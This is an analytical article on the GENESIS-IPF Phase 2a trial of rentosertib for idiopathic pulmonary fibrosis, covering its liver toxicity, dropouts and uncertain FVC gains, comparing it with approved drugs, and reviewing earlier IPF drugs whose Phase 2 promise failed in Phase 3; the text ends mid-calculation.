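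The company reports that adverse events in GENESIS-IPF went away once patients stopped taking the drug. If that holds for the liver injuries, regular testing could prevent most of the lasting damage. The safety summary in the listing document omits how high the liver enzymes rose and whether bilirubin rose with them, both of which would help in assessing the injuries.

### The overlap with nintedanib

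Four of the seven patients who left because of liver problems were also taking nintedanib, which can raise liver enzymes by itself. The two drugs may strain the liver more together than either does alone, or one may raise the blood level of the other. Nintedanib alone may have caused some of the injuries. Its liver effects usually appear in the first three months of treatment, so this is less likely for patients who had already taken it for longer.

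Whether four out of seven is more than expected depends on how many participants took nintedanib. About half were on an antifibrotic, and some of those took pirfenidone. If a quarter of all participants took nintedanib, we would expect about two of the seven to be on it, and the chance of four or more would be about 7%. If 40% took it, that chance would be nearly 30%. The overlap is a good reason to watch patients on both drugs closely, but it is far from proof of an interaction.

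Nintedanib also can't explain all the cases, because three of the seven patients were not taking it. Not giving rentosertib to nintedanib users might reduce liver injuries but would probably not eliminate them. It would also exclude many of the patients who might want to combine the two drugs.

### Diarrhoea and low potassium

Diarrhoea was the other main reason for stopping treatment. Nintedanib often causes it, so some cases may again reflect the combination with rentosertib. In a 12-week trial of bexotegrast, another experimental IPF drug, 13 of the 15 patients who had diarrhoea on bexotegrast were also taking nintedanib (Healio, 2024).

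Some patients also had low potassium. Diarrhoea causes the body to lose potassium, so the two may be linked. A mild shortage causes few symptoms and supplements usually correct it, but a severe one weakens the muscles and can disturb the heartbeat. The risk is greater for older people who take diuretics, which also lower potassium.

Novara and colleagues describe the liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium as rare. That is hard to reconcile with seven of the 71 patients stopping treatment because of liver problems. European regulators call a side effect rare if it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, and a trial with 54 people on the drug would almost certainly miss anything that uncommon.

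### How many patients stopped

Two patients on placebo stopped early, as did two on 30 mg once a day, six on 30 mg twice a day and six on 60 mg once a day. In the two groups that took 60 mg a day, 12 of 36 patients stopped early, compared with 4 of 35 in the other two. If dose made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 20. Nobody planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than that figure implies, but it would not be surprising if a higher daily dose caused more dropouts.

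The losses also weaken the FVC result. According to the listing document, individual changes in FVC in the 60 mg once-daily group had a standard deviation of 141.1 mL. The published margin of error for that group's average is 87.5 mL. The usual formula links the two through the number of patients, n:

1.96 × 141.1 / √n = 87.5

This gives n = 10, and the same calculation for the placebo group gives 14. The headline gain of 98.4 mL seems to come from 10 of the 18 patients in that treatment group. If the other eight had changed as much as the average placebo patient, the group's average gain would have been about 46 mL. The company's statistical model estimated an advantage over placebo of 97 mL, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −39 to 234 mL, so chance could explain the difference.

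In GENESIS-IPF, 18.5% of patients on rentosertib and 12% of those on placebo stopped treatment because of adverse events within 12 weeks. In the INPULSIS trials of nintedanib, an approved drug, 19% of patients on nintedanib and 13% of those on placebo did so over a year. Patients stopped sooner in GENESIS-IPF even on placebo, and the excess over placebo was similar for the two drugs, at about 7 percentage points for rentosertib and 6 for nintedanib.

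That similarity means little, because the rentosertib estimate depends on just two placebo patients, and the true excess could plausibly be anything from zero to about 25 points. Multiplying the 12-week rate to get an annual one would also be a mistake. The dropout rate may fall later, because people who can't tolerate a drug often find out in the first few weeks, but some patients who put up with diarrhoea for three months would not do so for years.

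### Acute exacerbations

Three of the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day, the group with the largest gain in FVC, had an acute exacerbation, compared with one of the 17 on placebo. Acute exacerbations are the events that a drug for IPF most needs to prevent, so this difference would be worrying if the numbers were larger.

Four patients with exacerbations are too few to show whether rentosertib raises or lowers the risk. If the same four would have had an exacerbation whatever they took, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the 60 mg group about a third of the time. The confidence interval for the risk is about 4% to 41% on 60 mg and near zero to 29% on placebo. The data are compatible with rentosertib cutting the risk by two-thirds or raising it about 25-fold.

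The two groups also had more exacerbations than expected, with four among 35 patients in 12 weeks. At a rate of one patient in ten a year, they would have had about one. The participants may have been sicker than average, or the doctors may have counted milder episodes. Even if the true 12-week risks were 17% and 6%, as observed, a trial would need about 130 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

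### Was the drug well tolerated?

PUMCH, the lead investigator's hospital, describes rentosertib's safety profile as "favorable". In its July 2026 announcement of the Phase 3 trial, Insilico Medicine used the more modest phrase "manageable safety and tolerability", which fits the data better. Most adverse events were mild or moderate, and the investigators attributed no deaths to the drug. IPF is usually fatal, so many patients would reasonably accept monthly blood tests and some diarrhoea for a real benefit.

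"Well tolerated" is harder to defend for the 60 mg once-daily dose, because a third of the patients who took it did not complete 12 weeks. People with IPF would need to take an effective drug for years. No more patients dropped out on 30 mg once daily than on placebo, but that dose showed no sign of improving FVC.

The trial also could not rule out uncommon but dangerous harms. If rentosertib caused liver failure in one patient in 200, the chance of seeing no cases among 54 people would be about 76%. Twelve weeks is too short to reveal damage that builds up slowly, including any harm from suppressing the signals that help the lungs repair themselves.

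## Do the Phase 2a data suggest an improvement over the approved drugs?

No trial has randomly assigned patients to either rentosertib or an approved IPF drug, so any claim that rentosertib is better rests on comparing results from different trials. Based on the reported averages, 60 mg of rentosertib once a day looks at least as good as any approved drug. But the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be smaller than nintedanib's.

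### The case for an improvement

The approved drugs slow the loss of FVC, but patients on each of them lost more than 100 mL on average in their year-long trials. By contrast, the 60 mg once-daily group in GENESIS-IPF gained 98 mL in 12 weeks. Zuojun Xu, the trial's principal investigator, said in comments published by GEN that the drug might be able to "stop or even reverse" the disease.

The difference from placebo, 119 mL, is also large. It is close to the top of nintedanib's one-year range of 94 to 125 mL and well above nerandomilast's 69 mL. The contrast with nintedanib is sharper at 12 weeks, the same point in treatment. *Efficacy and safety of nintedanib in patients with advanced idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* reports that by then, patients in the INPULSIS trials had lost 25 mL on nintedanib and 79 mL on placebo. The difference of 53 mL is less than half of rentosertib's.

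The placebo patients in GENESIS-IPF lost only 20 mL, so an unusually bad placebo group does not explain rentosertib's advantage. If they had lost 79 mL, as in INPULSIS, the advantage would have been 177 mL. Patients who took 60 mg once a day without another antifibrotic gained 188 mL on average, and none of the approved drugs' main trials reported an average gain close to that. Insilico Medicine's statistical model estimated an advantage of 97 mL, which would still be nearly twice nintedanib's advantage over the same period.

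### How uncertain the advantage is

The nintedanib figure comes from about 1,060 patients and the rentosertib figure from at most 35. Based on the published standard errors, the confidence interval for nintedanib's 12-week difference is about 24 to 83 mL, while rentosertib's is about −10 to 245 mL.

Subtracting nintedanib's difference from rentosertib's leaves an advantage of 65 mL for rentosertib. The margin of error for that advantage combines the margins from both trials:

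√(125² + 29²) ≈ 128 mL

Rentosertib could therefore be anywhere from about 60 mL worse than nintedanib to about 190 mL better. On these numbers it is more likely to be better than worse, but the calculation assumes that the two sets of trials differed only in the drug.

Nintedanib's record suggests that this assumption is unsafe. The INMARK trial compared nintedanib with placebo for 12 weeks in 346 patients with well-preserved lungs. *Effects of nintedanib on circulating biomarkers of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Jenkins, Cottin and colleagues, 2024) estimates the drug's effect on FVC at 72 or 82 mL, depending on which blood protein was included in the model. That is 20 to 30 mL better than its effect over 12 weeks in INPULSIS. Chance or differences between the patients could explain the gap, and either could also make a new drug look better than it is.

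### What happened to nerandomilast's early result

Nerandomilast's 12-week Phase 2 trial was much like GENESIS-IPF, but it had 147 patients and tested only one dose, 18 mg twice a day. Lung function also appeared to stop declining in this trial. *Phosphodiesterase 4B inhibition*, a review of this type of drug, describes lung function as having stabilised.

Among patients without background therapy, FVC rose by 5.7 mL on nerandomilast and fell by 81.7 mL on placebo. The difference was 88.4 mL, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 29.5 to 154.2 mL. Among patients on nintedanib or pirfenidone, FVC rose by 2.7 mL on nerandomilast and fell by 59.2 mL on placebo, a difference of 62.4 mL (6.3 to 125.5). Both intervals exclude zero, so these results are stronger evidence of a benefit than those of GENESIS-IPF.

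In the year-long Phase 3 trial, patients on the same dose lost an average of 115 mL. Those without background therapy lost 79 mL, whereas the corresponding Phase 2 group had gained slightly. The drug had not stopped the disease, and the twelve-week Phase 2 trial was too short to show the remaining decline clearly.

The difference from placebo was much more consistent, at 62 to 88 mL after 12 weeks in Phase 2 and 69 mL after 52 weeks in Phase 3. Shahzad and colleagues, who combined results from 2,498 patients with IPF or other kinds of lung scarring, also found a difference of 69 mL, with an interval of 52 to 86 mL. The Phase 2 trial was therefore a fair guide to nerandomilast's benefit over placebo, but a poor guide to whether patients would keep their lung capacity.

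This is a good reason not to make much of the gain in GENESIS-IPF. If rentosertib's advantage of 119 mL is real and lasts a year, and patients on placebo lose 184 mL, as they did in nerandomilast's Phase 3 trial, then patients on rentosertib would lose 65 mL. That would be a better result than any approved drug has had in its main trials, but still a decline.

Multiplying the 12-week advantage by four to get an annual one would also be a mistake. Nerandomilast's advantage did not grow between the two trials. In INPULSIS, nintedanib's was 53 mL at week 12, 54 mL at week 24 and roughly twice that after a year. *Home spirometry in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Noth, Cottin and colleagues, 2021) reports that patients who took nintedanib throughout the INMARK trial lost FVC at a rate of 89 mL a year, despite the clear benefit at week 12.

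Early gains are also more common than coverage of rentosertib suggests. A Phase 2a trial of another experimental pill, GRI-0621, found a placebo-adjusted difference of 99 mL, or 139 mL in patients who were also taking an antifibrotic, according to HCPLive (2026). *ERS Congress 2025* reports that patients on a third candidate, buloxibutid, gained an average of 23 mL over 36 weeks, while the comparison group lost 114 mL. Several of these drugs may be better than the approved ones, but small trials also produce many impressive averages by chance.

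### The results side by side

| Drug and trial | Patients compared | Weeks | FVC change on drug (mL) | FVC change on placebo (mL) | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib 60 mg once a day, GENESIS-IPF | 35 | 12 | +98 | −20 | 119 (about −10 to 245) |
| Nerandomilast, Phase 2, no background therapy | 147 with the row below | 12 | +6 | −82 | 88 (30 to 154) |
| Nerandomilast, Phase 2, with background therapy | | 12 | +3 | −59 | 62 (6 to 126) |
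| Nintedanib, INPULSIS | About 1,060 | 12 | −25 | −79 | 53 (24 to 83) |
| Deupirfenidone 825 mg, Phase 2b | 129 | 26 | −22 | −113 | 91 (12 to 170) |
| Pirfenidone, same Phase 2b trial | 128 | 26 | −52 | −113 | 61 (−18 to 140) |
| Nerandomilast 18 mg, Phase 3 | About 785 | 52 | −115 | −184 | 69 (30 to 107) |

Rentosertib has the largest difference in the table and the widest interval. Every other estimate of a drug's effect falls inside that interval.

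### Choosing the best of three doses

The comparison above uses the best performing of rentosertib's three regimens, which biases it in the drug's favor. With about 18 patients per group and the variation seen in this trial, the best of three equally effective regimens would exceed their true average effect by roughly 35 mL by chance alone. Nerandomilast's Phase 2 trial and INPULSIS each tested a single dose, so their figures don't have this bias.

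A more cautious approach is to combine all the doses. The three rentosertib groups gained an average of about 30 mL, or 51 mL more than placebo, which is almost the same as nintedanib's difference from placebo at 12 weeks. Combining the doses could understate rentosertib's effect if 30 mg a day is too little to work. Still, the drug's apparent superiority depends heavily on assuming that 60 mg once a day really is much better than 30 mg twice a day.

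Larger trials have also produced surprising results across doses. Admilparant, another experimental IPF pill, recently completed a Phase 3 trial in about 1,255 patients. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the 60 mg dose significantly slowed the loss of FVC over a year, while the 120 mg dose fell short of statistical significance. The company has not yet published the size of either effect, so the two doses may turn out to be similarly effective. But if a trial of that size can leave the order of the doses unclear, the Phase 2a trial, with 18 patients per group, cannot establish which dose works better.

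### Different patients, different background therapy

A drug can prevent more loss in patients who are declining quickly. The placebo groups in the table lost between 20 and 82 mL in 12 weeks, and much of that variation may be chance. The GENESIS-IPF figure is particularly doubtful because one patient's suspect baseline reading may have changed it by about 40 mL.

According to an industry column in Drug Discovery News, Qureight, a company that worked with Insilico Medicine, analysed lung scans and found no statistically significant difference in disease severity between the trial's groups at the start. This is weak evidence that the groups were similar, because the trial was so small. Starting FVC, for example, varies so much between patients that the averages of two groups of 18 could differ by 500 mL without the difference being significant.

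Background therapy also complicates the comparison. About half of the patients in GENESIS-IPF took another antifibrotic, while none in INPULSIS did, which should have put rentosertib at a disadvantage. But its benefit came almost entirely from patients who took no other antifibrotic. In its Phase 2 trial, nerandomilast helped patients both with and without another antifibrotic, so there is better evidence for adding it to existing treatment than for adding rentosertib.

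GENESIS-IPF cannot show whether rentosertib alone is better than nintedanib alone. Patients and their doctors had chosen nintedanib before the trial began, perhaps because the disease was advancing. Comparing participants on nintedanib and placebo with those on rentosertib alone would therefore mix the effects of the drugs with the reasons for taking nintedanib.

### Missing patients and unreliable readings

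The trials also handle deaths and dropouts differently, and the method can change the results considerably, as it did for pirfenidone. In GENESIS-IPF, the main reported gain seems to come from only 10 of the 18 patients. Dropouts may also have affected nerandomilast's early result. *Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, a review of current and future treatments, reports that 13 patients on the drug stopped the Phase 2 trial because of health problems, compared with none on placebo.

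Average FVC loss can be misleading, as two trials of nintedanib show. In INSTAGE, which enrolled patients with advanced disease, those taking nintedanib alone lost an average of 58 mL in 24 weeks, only slightly more than the 53 mL in INPULSIS. But by week 24, 51% of the INSTAGE patients had died or lost at least 5 percentage points of predicted FVC, compared with 30% in INPULSIS. The averages may be similar partly because patients who died or became too ill for the test no longer contributed to them.

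The breathing test can also make results differ between trials. In INMARK, patients blew into a spirometer both at home and at the clinic. Noth and colleagues found almost no correlation between the changes measured at home and at the clinic after four weeks, and only a weak one after a year. Clinic readings varied much less, so trials rightly rely on them, but the quality of supervision during clinic tests can still differ between trials.

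### Could statistics solve the problem?

A network meta-analysis uses a shared comparator, usually placebo, to compare drugs that nobody has tested against each other. If drug A beats placebo by 100 mL and drug B beats it by 60 mL, the estimated advantage of A over B is 40 mL. Like the nintedanib calculation above, this works only if the trials are similar enough.

*Network meta-analysis of pharmacological treatments for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* combines 116 studies and ranks nerandomilast above nintedanib on FVC, with improvements of 5.5 and 2.7 over the control group. The scale appears to be percentage points of predicted FVC. If so, the figure for nerandomilast is nearly three times the effect of about 1.9 points in its Phase 3 trial. The analysis also gives pamrevlumab, which failed in Phase 3, almost the same benefit as nintedanib, and gives pirfenidone only a third as much. These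 results are hard to reconcile with the main trials. Adding rentosertib to such a ranking would imply more precision than the data can support.

### What a direct comparison looks like

The testing of deupirfenidone shows what better evidence requires. Deupirfenidone is pirfenidone with three hydrogen atoms replaced by deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. This substitution changes how the body processes the drug. Its developer, PureTech Health, hoped patients could take a larger effective dose without more side effects.

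*Deupirfenidone compared with pirfenidone and placebo in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (ELEVATE-IPF)* (Maher, Hamblin and colleagues, 2026) reports a Phase 2b trial of 257 patients in 14 countries. The researchers randomly assigned patients to one of two doses of deupirfenidone, the standard dose of pirfenidone, or placebo for 26 weeks. No patient took another antifibrotic, and reviewers at a central laboratory decided which breathing tests were good enough to count.

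Patients lost an average of 21.5 mL on the higher dose of deupirfenidone, 80.7 mL on the lower dose, 51.6 mL on pirfenidone and 112.5 mL on placebo. The higher dose was significantly better than placebo and pirfenidone was not, but this does not show that deupirfenidone is the better drug. Patients on the higher dose lost about 30 mL less than those on pirfenidone, and combining the two drugs' margins of error gives an interval of roughly −50 to 110 mL for that difference. The trial was not large enough to show which works better, as Maher and colleagues acknowledge.

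The main analysis combined both doses of deupirfenidone and gave a more conservative estimate than the headline figure, an advantage over placebo of 62 mL (interval −6 to 116 mL). It also used placebo data from earlier trials, giving them less weight if they disagreed with the new data.

Including pirfenidone also helped check whether the trial could detect a useful drug. It seems that it could, because pirfenidone's advantage over placebo, 61 mL in half a year, was about what earlier trials would suggest. GENESIS-IPF did not include an approved drug as a comparator. If an approved drug had also produced an average gain of 100 mL in the same hospitals, we would suspect that something other than rentosertib was raising the readings.

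Stomach and bowel problems were about as common on the higher dose of deupirfenidone (about 53% of patients) as on pirfenidone (52%). Five patients died on pirfenidone and one on the higher dose of deupirfenidone. These numbers are too small to show a difference in survival, but the deaths left gaps in the pirfenidone group's FVC results. The analysis did not penalize deaths, which may have made pirfenidone look more effective than it was.

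Toby Maher, who led the deupirfenidone trial, told Healio that there would be "no immediate impact on the treatment of patients" (*Deupirfenidone reduces FVC decline, well tolerated in IPF at 26 weeks*, 2024). That trial was more than three times the size of GENESIS-IPF, lasted twice as long, and included an approved drug for comparison.

The next step is SURPASS-IPF, a Phase 3 trial comparing deupirfenidone directly with pirfenidone. Pulmonary Fibrosis News' *New IPF treatment moves ahead after encouraging study results* reports that the trial's main goal is to establish whether deupirfenidone slows the loss of FVC more than pirfenidone does. Registry details reproduced by Tundra Space list 1,100 patients, 52 weeks of treatment, a planned start in April 2026 and completion in July 2029. Both drugs come in orange capsules of the same size, so patients cannot tell them apart by sight.

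### What such a trial of rentosertib would need

A head-to-head trial has to be large because the difference between two working drugs is usually smaller than the difference between a drug and placebo. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The confidence interval from nerandomilast's Phase 3 trial implies a standard deviation of about 275 mL for the change in FVC over a year. With that standard deviation, detecting a difference of 100 mL takes about 120 patients per group, and detecting 50 mL takes about 480. With 550 per group, SURPASS-IPF should be able to detect a difference of about 47 mL if few patients drop out.

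If rentosertib's advantage over placebo stayed at 119 mL for a year, it would be only 9 mL larger than nintedanib's average advantage in INPULSIS, which was about 110 mL. A trial would need nearly 15,000 patients per group to detect that difference. No company would run such a trial, and the difference would hardly matter to patients. For rentosertib to be convincingly better than nintedanib, its advantage over placebo would have to keep growing after week 12.

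The company could instead run a non-inferiority trial, which would test whether rentosertib is not much worse than nintedanib. The company would choose in advance how much worse is acceptable, and that margin must be well below nintedanib's own effect, or a useless drug could pass. This approach makes most sense for a drug that is easier to take than nintedanib. Rentosertib has not yet been shown to be easier to take, and a third of patients on 60 mg once a day left within 12 weeks.

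Blinding would take some care, because rentosertib and nintedanib look different and patients take them at different times. The usual solution is a double-dummy design, in which each patient takes one real drug and a dummy version of the other. Some patients might still guess correctly which drug is real, because nintedanib can cause diarrhoea.

A new drug can also do worse than existing treatment in a direct comparison. HCPLive's *Pamufetinib Fails to Slow FVC Decline in Progressive Fibrosing ILD* (2026) describes a 26-week trial that compared pamufetinib with continued nintedanib or pirfenidone in 243 patients with IPF or other forms of progressive lung scarring. Although the patients had been getting worse on their existing treatment, they lost more forced vital capacity (FVC) on pamufetinib (158 mL on the higher dose and 96 mL on the lower) than on their old drugs (64 mL).

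Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico Medicine's chief executive, told reporters in July 2026 that rentosertib would be the first of its kind "if we outperform the standard of care" and change the course of the disease. But *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) describes a placebo-controlled trial with no group assigned to an approved drug. This design is normal in IPF and can show whether rentosertib works, but it cannot directly show that rentosertib works better than nintedanib.

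### What specialists think

Two specialists made favourable comments in Insilico Medicine's article about the trial. Tejaswini Kulkarni, who directs the interstitial lung disease programme at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, called the results promising and said blocking TNIK could be a "novel and meaningful approach". Maher praised the AI-based search for a target as a roadmap for developing drugs with a better chance of approval. Neither claimed that rentosertib is better than the approved drugs, and a company is unlikely to publish unfavourable comments about its own product.

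The pharmacologist Simon Cruwys was hopeful about TNIK as a target but less sure about rentosertib. He told Saintsing that before starting a larger trial, he would "want to explain why they're not seeing additivity", meaning an extra benefit when patients take rentosertib with nintedanib or pirfenidone. The subgroups were too small to rule out such a benefit, but he is right that they gave no good evidence of one.

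Justin Oldham, who supports nerandomilast, told AJMC (2025) that the next trial should compare nerandomilast alone with nerandomilast plus another antifibrotic. Patients and doctors already have to choose between these options, and separate comparisons with placebo do not show which is better.

Cruwys also expects cost to matter, because nintedanib and pirfenidone are becoming cheaper as their patents expire. He argues that a new drug that adds no benefit on top of them would have to replace them, which would be difficult.

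## How often have early results in this disease held up?

Of eight IPF drugs with good Phase 2 results, four went on to slow the loss of FVC in a late-stage trial. The other four (ziritaxestat, zinpentraxin alfa, pamrevlumab and bexotegrast) have failed since 2021, and comparing rentosertib only with approved drugs would leave them out. Eight drugs is a small sample, and every drug that succeeded had a larger early trial than rentosertib's GENESIS-IPF trial.

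### Ziritaxestat: a gain in 23 patients

Ziritaxestat's early result most resembled rentosertib's. The drug blocks autotaxin, an enzyme that helps produce lysophosphatidic acid (LPA), a signalling molecule that promotes scarring. In a 12-week Phase 2a trial of 23 patients, FVC rose by 25 mL on ziritaxestat and fell by 70 mL on placebo, according to the review *Advances in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis diagnosis and treatment*. LPA in the patients' blood fell by as much as 90%, so the drug was reaching its target.

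Two Phase 3 trials, ISABELA 1 and 2, then enrolled 1,306 patients. *Ziritaxestat, a Novel Autotaxin Inhibitor, and Lung Function in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Maher, Ford and colleagues, 2023) reports that patients lost 157 mL of FVC a year on the higher dose, 174 mL on the lower dose and 166 mL on placebo. The higher dose's advantage over placebo was 9 mL a year (confidence interval −33 to 51 mL). Patients on that dose were more likely to die than those on placebo (8.9% against 5.5%, hazard ratio 1.8, interval 1.1 to 3.0), and the trials were stopped early, in 2021.

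Maher and colleagues don't know why the early result didn't hold up, but suggest that the first trial was too small and too short and included little background therapy. *The future of clinical trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Spagnolo and Maher, 2024) puts more weight on an interaction with nintedanib. Ziritaxestat raises blood levels of nintedanib, and patients on its higher dose more often had to interrupt or reduce their nintedanib. The Phase 2a trial had excluded nintedanib users, so it could not have revealed the interaction.

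However, the interaction is unlikely to be the main reason for the failure. Patients who took neither nintedanib nor pirfenidone lost 155 mL a year on the higher dose and 149 mL on placebo, so the drug didn't appear to help them either. Those on nintedanib did slightly better with ziritaxestat than with placebo. The simplest explanation is that ziritaxestat never slowed the disease and that the early trial, with 23 patients, was too small to show this.

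LPA still fell in most of the Phase 3 patients who took the drug. A drug can therefore change the expected molecule in the blood without helping the patient, which is a reason for caution about the fall in COL1A1 in GENESIS-IPF. The comparison is imperfect because COL1A1 is part of collagen, which makes it more directly related to scarring than LPA is.

### Zinpentraxin alfa: two unusual patients on placebo

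Zinpentraxin alfa is a manufactured version of pentraxin-2, a blood protein that helps regulate wound healing. Its Phase 2 trial had 117 patients and lasted 28 weeks. Patients on the drug lost an average of 2.5 percentage points of predicted FVC, compared with 4.8 for those on placebo, according to *Long-term evaluation of the safety and efficacy of recombinant human pentraxin-2 (rhPTX-2)*. The distance patients could walk in six minutes hardly changed on the drug but fell by 32 metres on placebo. Both differences had p-values of 0.001 or less, so they seemed unlikely to be due to chance.

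In the Phase 3 trial, STARSCAPE, which enrolled 664 patients, average forced vital capacity fell over a year by 236 mL on zinpentraxin alfa and 215 mL on placebo. Richeldi, Schiffman, Behr and colleagues (2024), who reported these results, also re-examined the Phase 2 data and found that extreme losses in two placebo patients had produced the apparent benefit. Without those two patients, the drug and placebo groups declined at similar rates. Spagnolo and Maher report that the two patients lost more than 2,000 mL a year. The placebo group had only about 40 people, so two of them losing 2,000 mL a year instead of 200 mL would add about 90 mL to the group's average annual loss.

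Many patients kept taking the drug after the Phase 2 trial and still seemed to benefit for the rest of the first year. But this extension had no placebo group, so it could not correct the mistake.

GENESIS-IPF was even smaller and just as vulnerable to outliers, although its one suspect placebo reading probably made rentosertib look worse. Spagnolo and Maher recommend repeating the analysis without outliers, as Insilico Medicine did, and comparing medians as well as averages.

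### Pamrevlumab: perhaps a small effect

Pamrevlumab's failure is less clear-cut. The drug is an infused antibody that blocks connective tissue growth factor, a protein that promotes scarring. In mice with radiation-damaged lungs, it had reversed some of the scarring. The Phase 2 trial, PRAISE, followed 103 patients for 48 weeks. Patients on pamrevlumab lost 2.9 percentage points of predicted FVC, compared with 7.2 for those on placebo, according to *Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, the review of current and future treatments. For someone with a predicted FVC of 3,500 mL, that difference is about 150 mL.

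The Phase 3 trial, ZEPHYRUS-1, enrolled 356 patients for the same length of time. Raghu, Richeldi and colleagues (2024), in *Pamrevlumab for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, report losses of 260 mL on the drug and 330 mL on placebo. The 70 mL difference had a confidence interval from −60 to 190 mL. Zuojun Xu, the principal investigator of the rentosertib trial GENESIS-IPF, co-authored the report and so has first-hand experience of a promising Phase 2 result that did not hold up in Phase 3.

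That 70 mL is almost exactly the benefit that led to nerandomilast's approval, in a trial more than three times as large. The company had planned ZEPHYRUS-1 to detect a difference of 120 mL, and a trial of that size will often miss a smaller one. Pamrevlumab may therefore have slowed the loss of FVC a little, but the other outcomes give this little support. Twenty-three patients died in each group, and scarring on lung scans increased by about as much on the drug as on placebo.

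Raghu and colleagues point out that the Phase 3 patients had more advanced disease than those in the earlier trial and could start nintedanib or pirfenidone if they got worse. But 19% of patients on pamrevlumab started one of these drugs, compared with 15% on placebo, which if anything should have helped the pamrevlumab group. Missing data may better explain why the results changed between the two trials. Only 78 of the 103 patients completed PRAISE, and Spagnolo and Maher warn that in small trials the method for filling in missing results can disproportionately influence the estimate. The same concern applies to GENESIS-IPF.

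### Bexotegrast: harm after week 12

Bexotegrast blocks two integrins, cell-surface proteins that activate the growth signal TGF-β. Among the first 90 patients in its 12-week Phase 2a trial, FVC fell by about 15 mL on the drug and 74 mL on placebo. The trial also showed no sign of harm. IPF-related side effects affected 7% of patients on bexotegrast and 10% on placebo, according to Pulmonary Fibrosis News' *Pliant discontinues Phase 2b/3 trial of IPF treatment bexotegrast*.

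The next trial, BEACON-IPF, combined Phase 2b and Phase 3. Its entry in CTIS, the EU's trial register, is titled *A randomized, double-blind, dose-ranging, placebo-controlled study to evaluate the efficacy and safety* and lists a planned 1,113 patients and 52 weeks of treatment. In January 2025, at a routine review, the trial's safety board recommended that dosing stop while it looked into safety events. The company ended the trial that spring.

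Pliant Therapeutics (2025), the drug's developer, later released the results. At week 12, bexotegrast again had an advantage over placebo, of 72 mL on the lower dose and 46 mL on the higher. By week 24, this had shrunk to 58 mL and 8 mL. Patients on the drug were also more likely than those on placebo to get worse, have an acute exacerbation, be hospitalized with breathing problems or die. The average time to disease progression on the drug was 33 weeks, and the company suggests this is why the 12-week trial showed no sign of harm.

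This is the most worrying precedent for rentosertib because the benefit at week 12 appeared in two separate trials and still did not protect patients. GENESIS-IPF ended at week 12 and had too few acute exacerbations to show whether rentosertib carries a similar risk.

An early benefit in FVC can later reverse. In the 26-week trial where pamufetinib did worse than existing treatment, patients on the higher dose lost less FVC than the comparison group until week 10 but had lost more by week 26 (*Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype*, 2026). A 12-week trial could have made the drug look useful.

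Liver problems can also end a drug's development even when its effect on FVC is good. *Beyond attenuation* (2026), a review of drug targets in IPF, describes a Phase 2 trial in which a pill called BMS-986020 slowed the loss of FVC over 26 weeks. The developer abandoned the drug because it raised liver enzymes and three patients developed inflamed gallbladders.

### The drugs that held up

In nintedanib's year-long Phase 2 trial of 432 patients, those on the dose now in use lost 60 mL of forced vital capacity, compared with 190 mL for those on placebo. That 130 mL advantage shrank only slightly in the two Phase 3 trials. Nerandomilast's advantage over placebo also held up.

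Pirfenidone's early results were harder to confirm. A Japanese Phase 2 trial of 107 patients suggested a benefit, but two nearly identical international trials then had different results. *The Management of Patients With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that after 72 weeks, patients in the first trial had lost 8.0 percentage points of predicted FVC on the full dose of pirfenidone and 12.4 on placebo. In the second, they had lost 9.0 and 9.6. Patients on the drug did about as well in both trials, and most of the difference came from the placebo groups, even though each had more than 170 people. Results from a placebo group of 17, as in GENESIS-IPF, will vary much more.

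If the company had run only the second trial, it might have abandoned a drug that ASCEND later showed to work. Chance may also explain why some of the other drugs failed, and pamrevlumab is the most likely example.

Admilparant is a provisional success. It blocks LPA1, a receptor through which LPA acts on cells. Its Phase 2 trial followed 276 patients with IPF for 26 weeks. Patients lost 1.2 percentage points of predicted FVC on 60 mg, 2.8 on 30 mg and 2.7 on placebo, according to Carriera and colleagues. In its Phase 3 trial, ALOFT-IPF, only the lower of two doses clearly slowed the loss of FVC. A second Phase 3 trial, ALOFT-PPF, covers 1,092 patients with other forms of progressive lung scarring. *Disease Mechanisms and Therapeutic Advances in Idiopathic and Progressive Pulmonary Fibrosis* listed it as active in May 2026, without results.

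Inhaled treprostinil has also succeeded in two Phase 3 trials. It does not belong in this count, because the early evidence for it came from patients who also had high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs.

| Drug | Phase 2 patients (weeks) | Advantage over placebo | Late-stage patients (weeks) | Advantage over placebo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziritaxestat | 23 (12) | 95 mL | 1,306 (52) | 9 mL | Failed, more deaths |
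| Zinpentraxin alfa | 117 (28) | 2.3 points | 664 (52) | −21 mL | Failed |
| Pamrevlumab | 103 (48) | 4.3 points | 356 (48) | 70 mL | Not significant |
| Bexotegrast | 90 (12) | 59 mL | 1,113 planned (52) | 58 mL and 8 mL at week 24 | Stopped for harm |
| Pirfenidone | 107 (about 39) | Benefit suggested | 779 in two trials (72) | 4.4 points and 0.6 points | Confirmed by a further trial |
| Nintedanib | 432 (52) | 130 mL | 1,066 in two trials (52) | 125 mL and 94 mL | Confirmed |
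| Nerandomilast | 147 (12) | 62 mL and 88 mL | 1,177 (52) | 69 mL | Confirmed |
| Admilparant | 276 (26) | 1.5 points | About 1,255 (52) | Unpublished | One of two doses worked |

"Points" are percentage points of predicted FVC. For trials that tested several doses, the Phase 2 figure is for the best dose, except for bexotegrast, whose figure combines the doses.

### Why early effects shrink

Companies tend to keep developing a drug when its early result is good, and some early results are good partly by luck. The luck does not carry over to the next trial, so the measured effect usually shrinks even if nothing about the drug or the patients has changed.

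The size of this bias depends on the size of the trial. With 18 patients per group and the variation in FVC seen in GENESIS-IPF, a standard deviation of about 180 mL, the standard error of the difference between two groups is:

180 × √(1/18 + 1/18) = 60 mL

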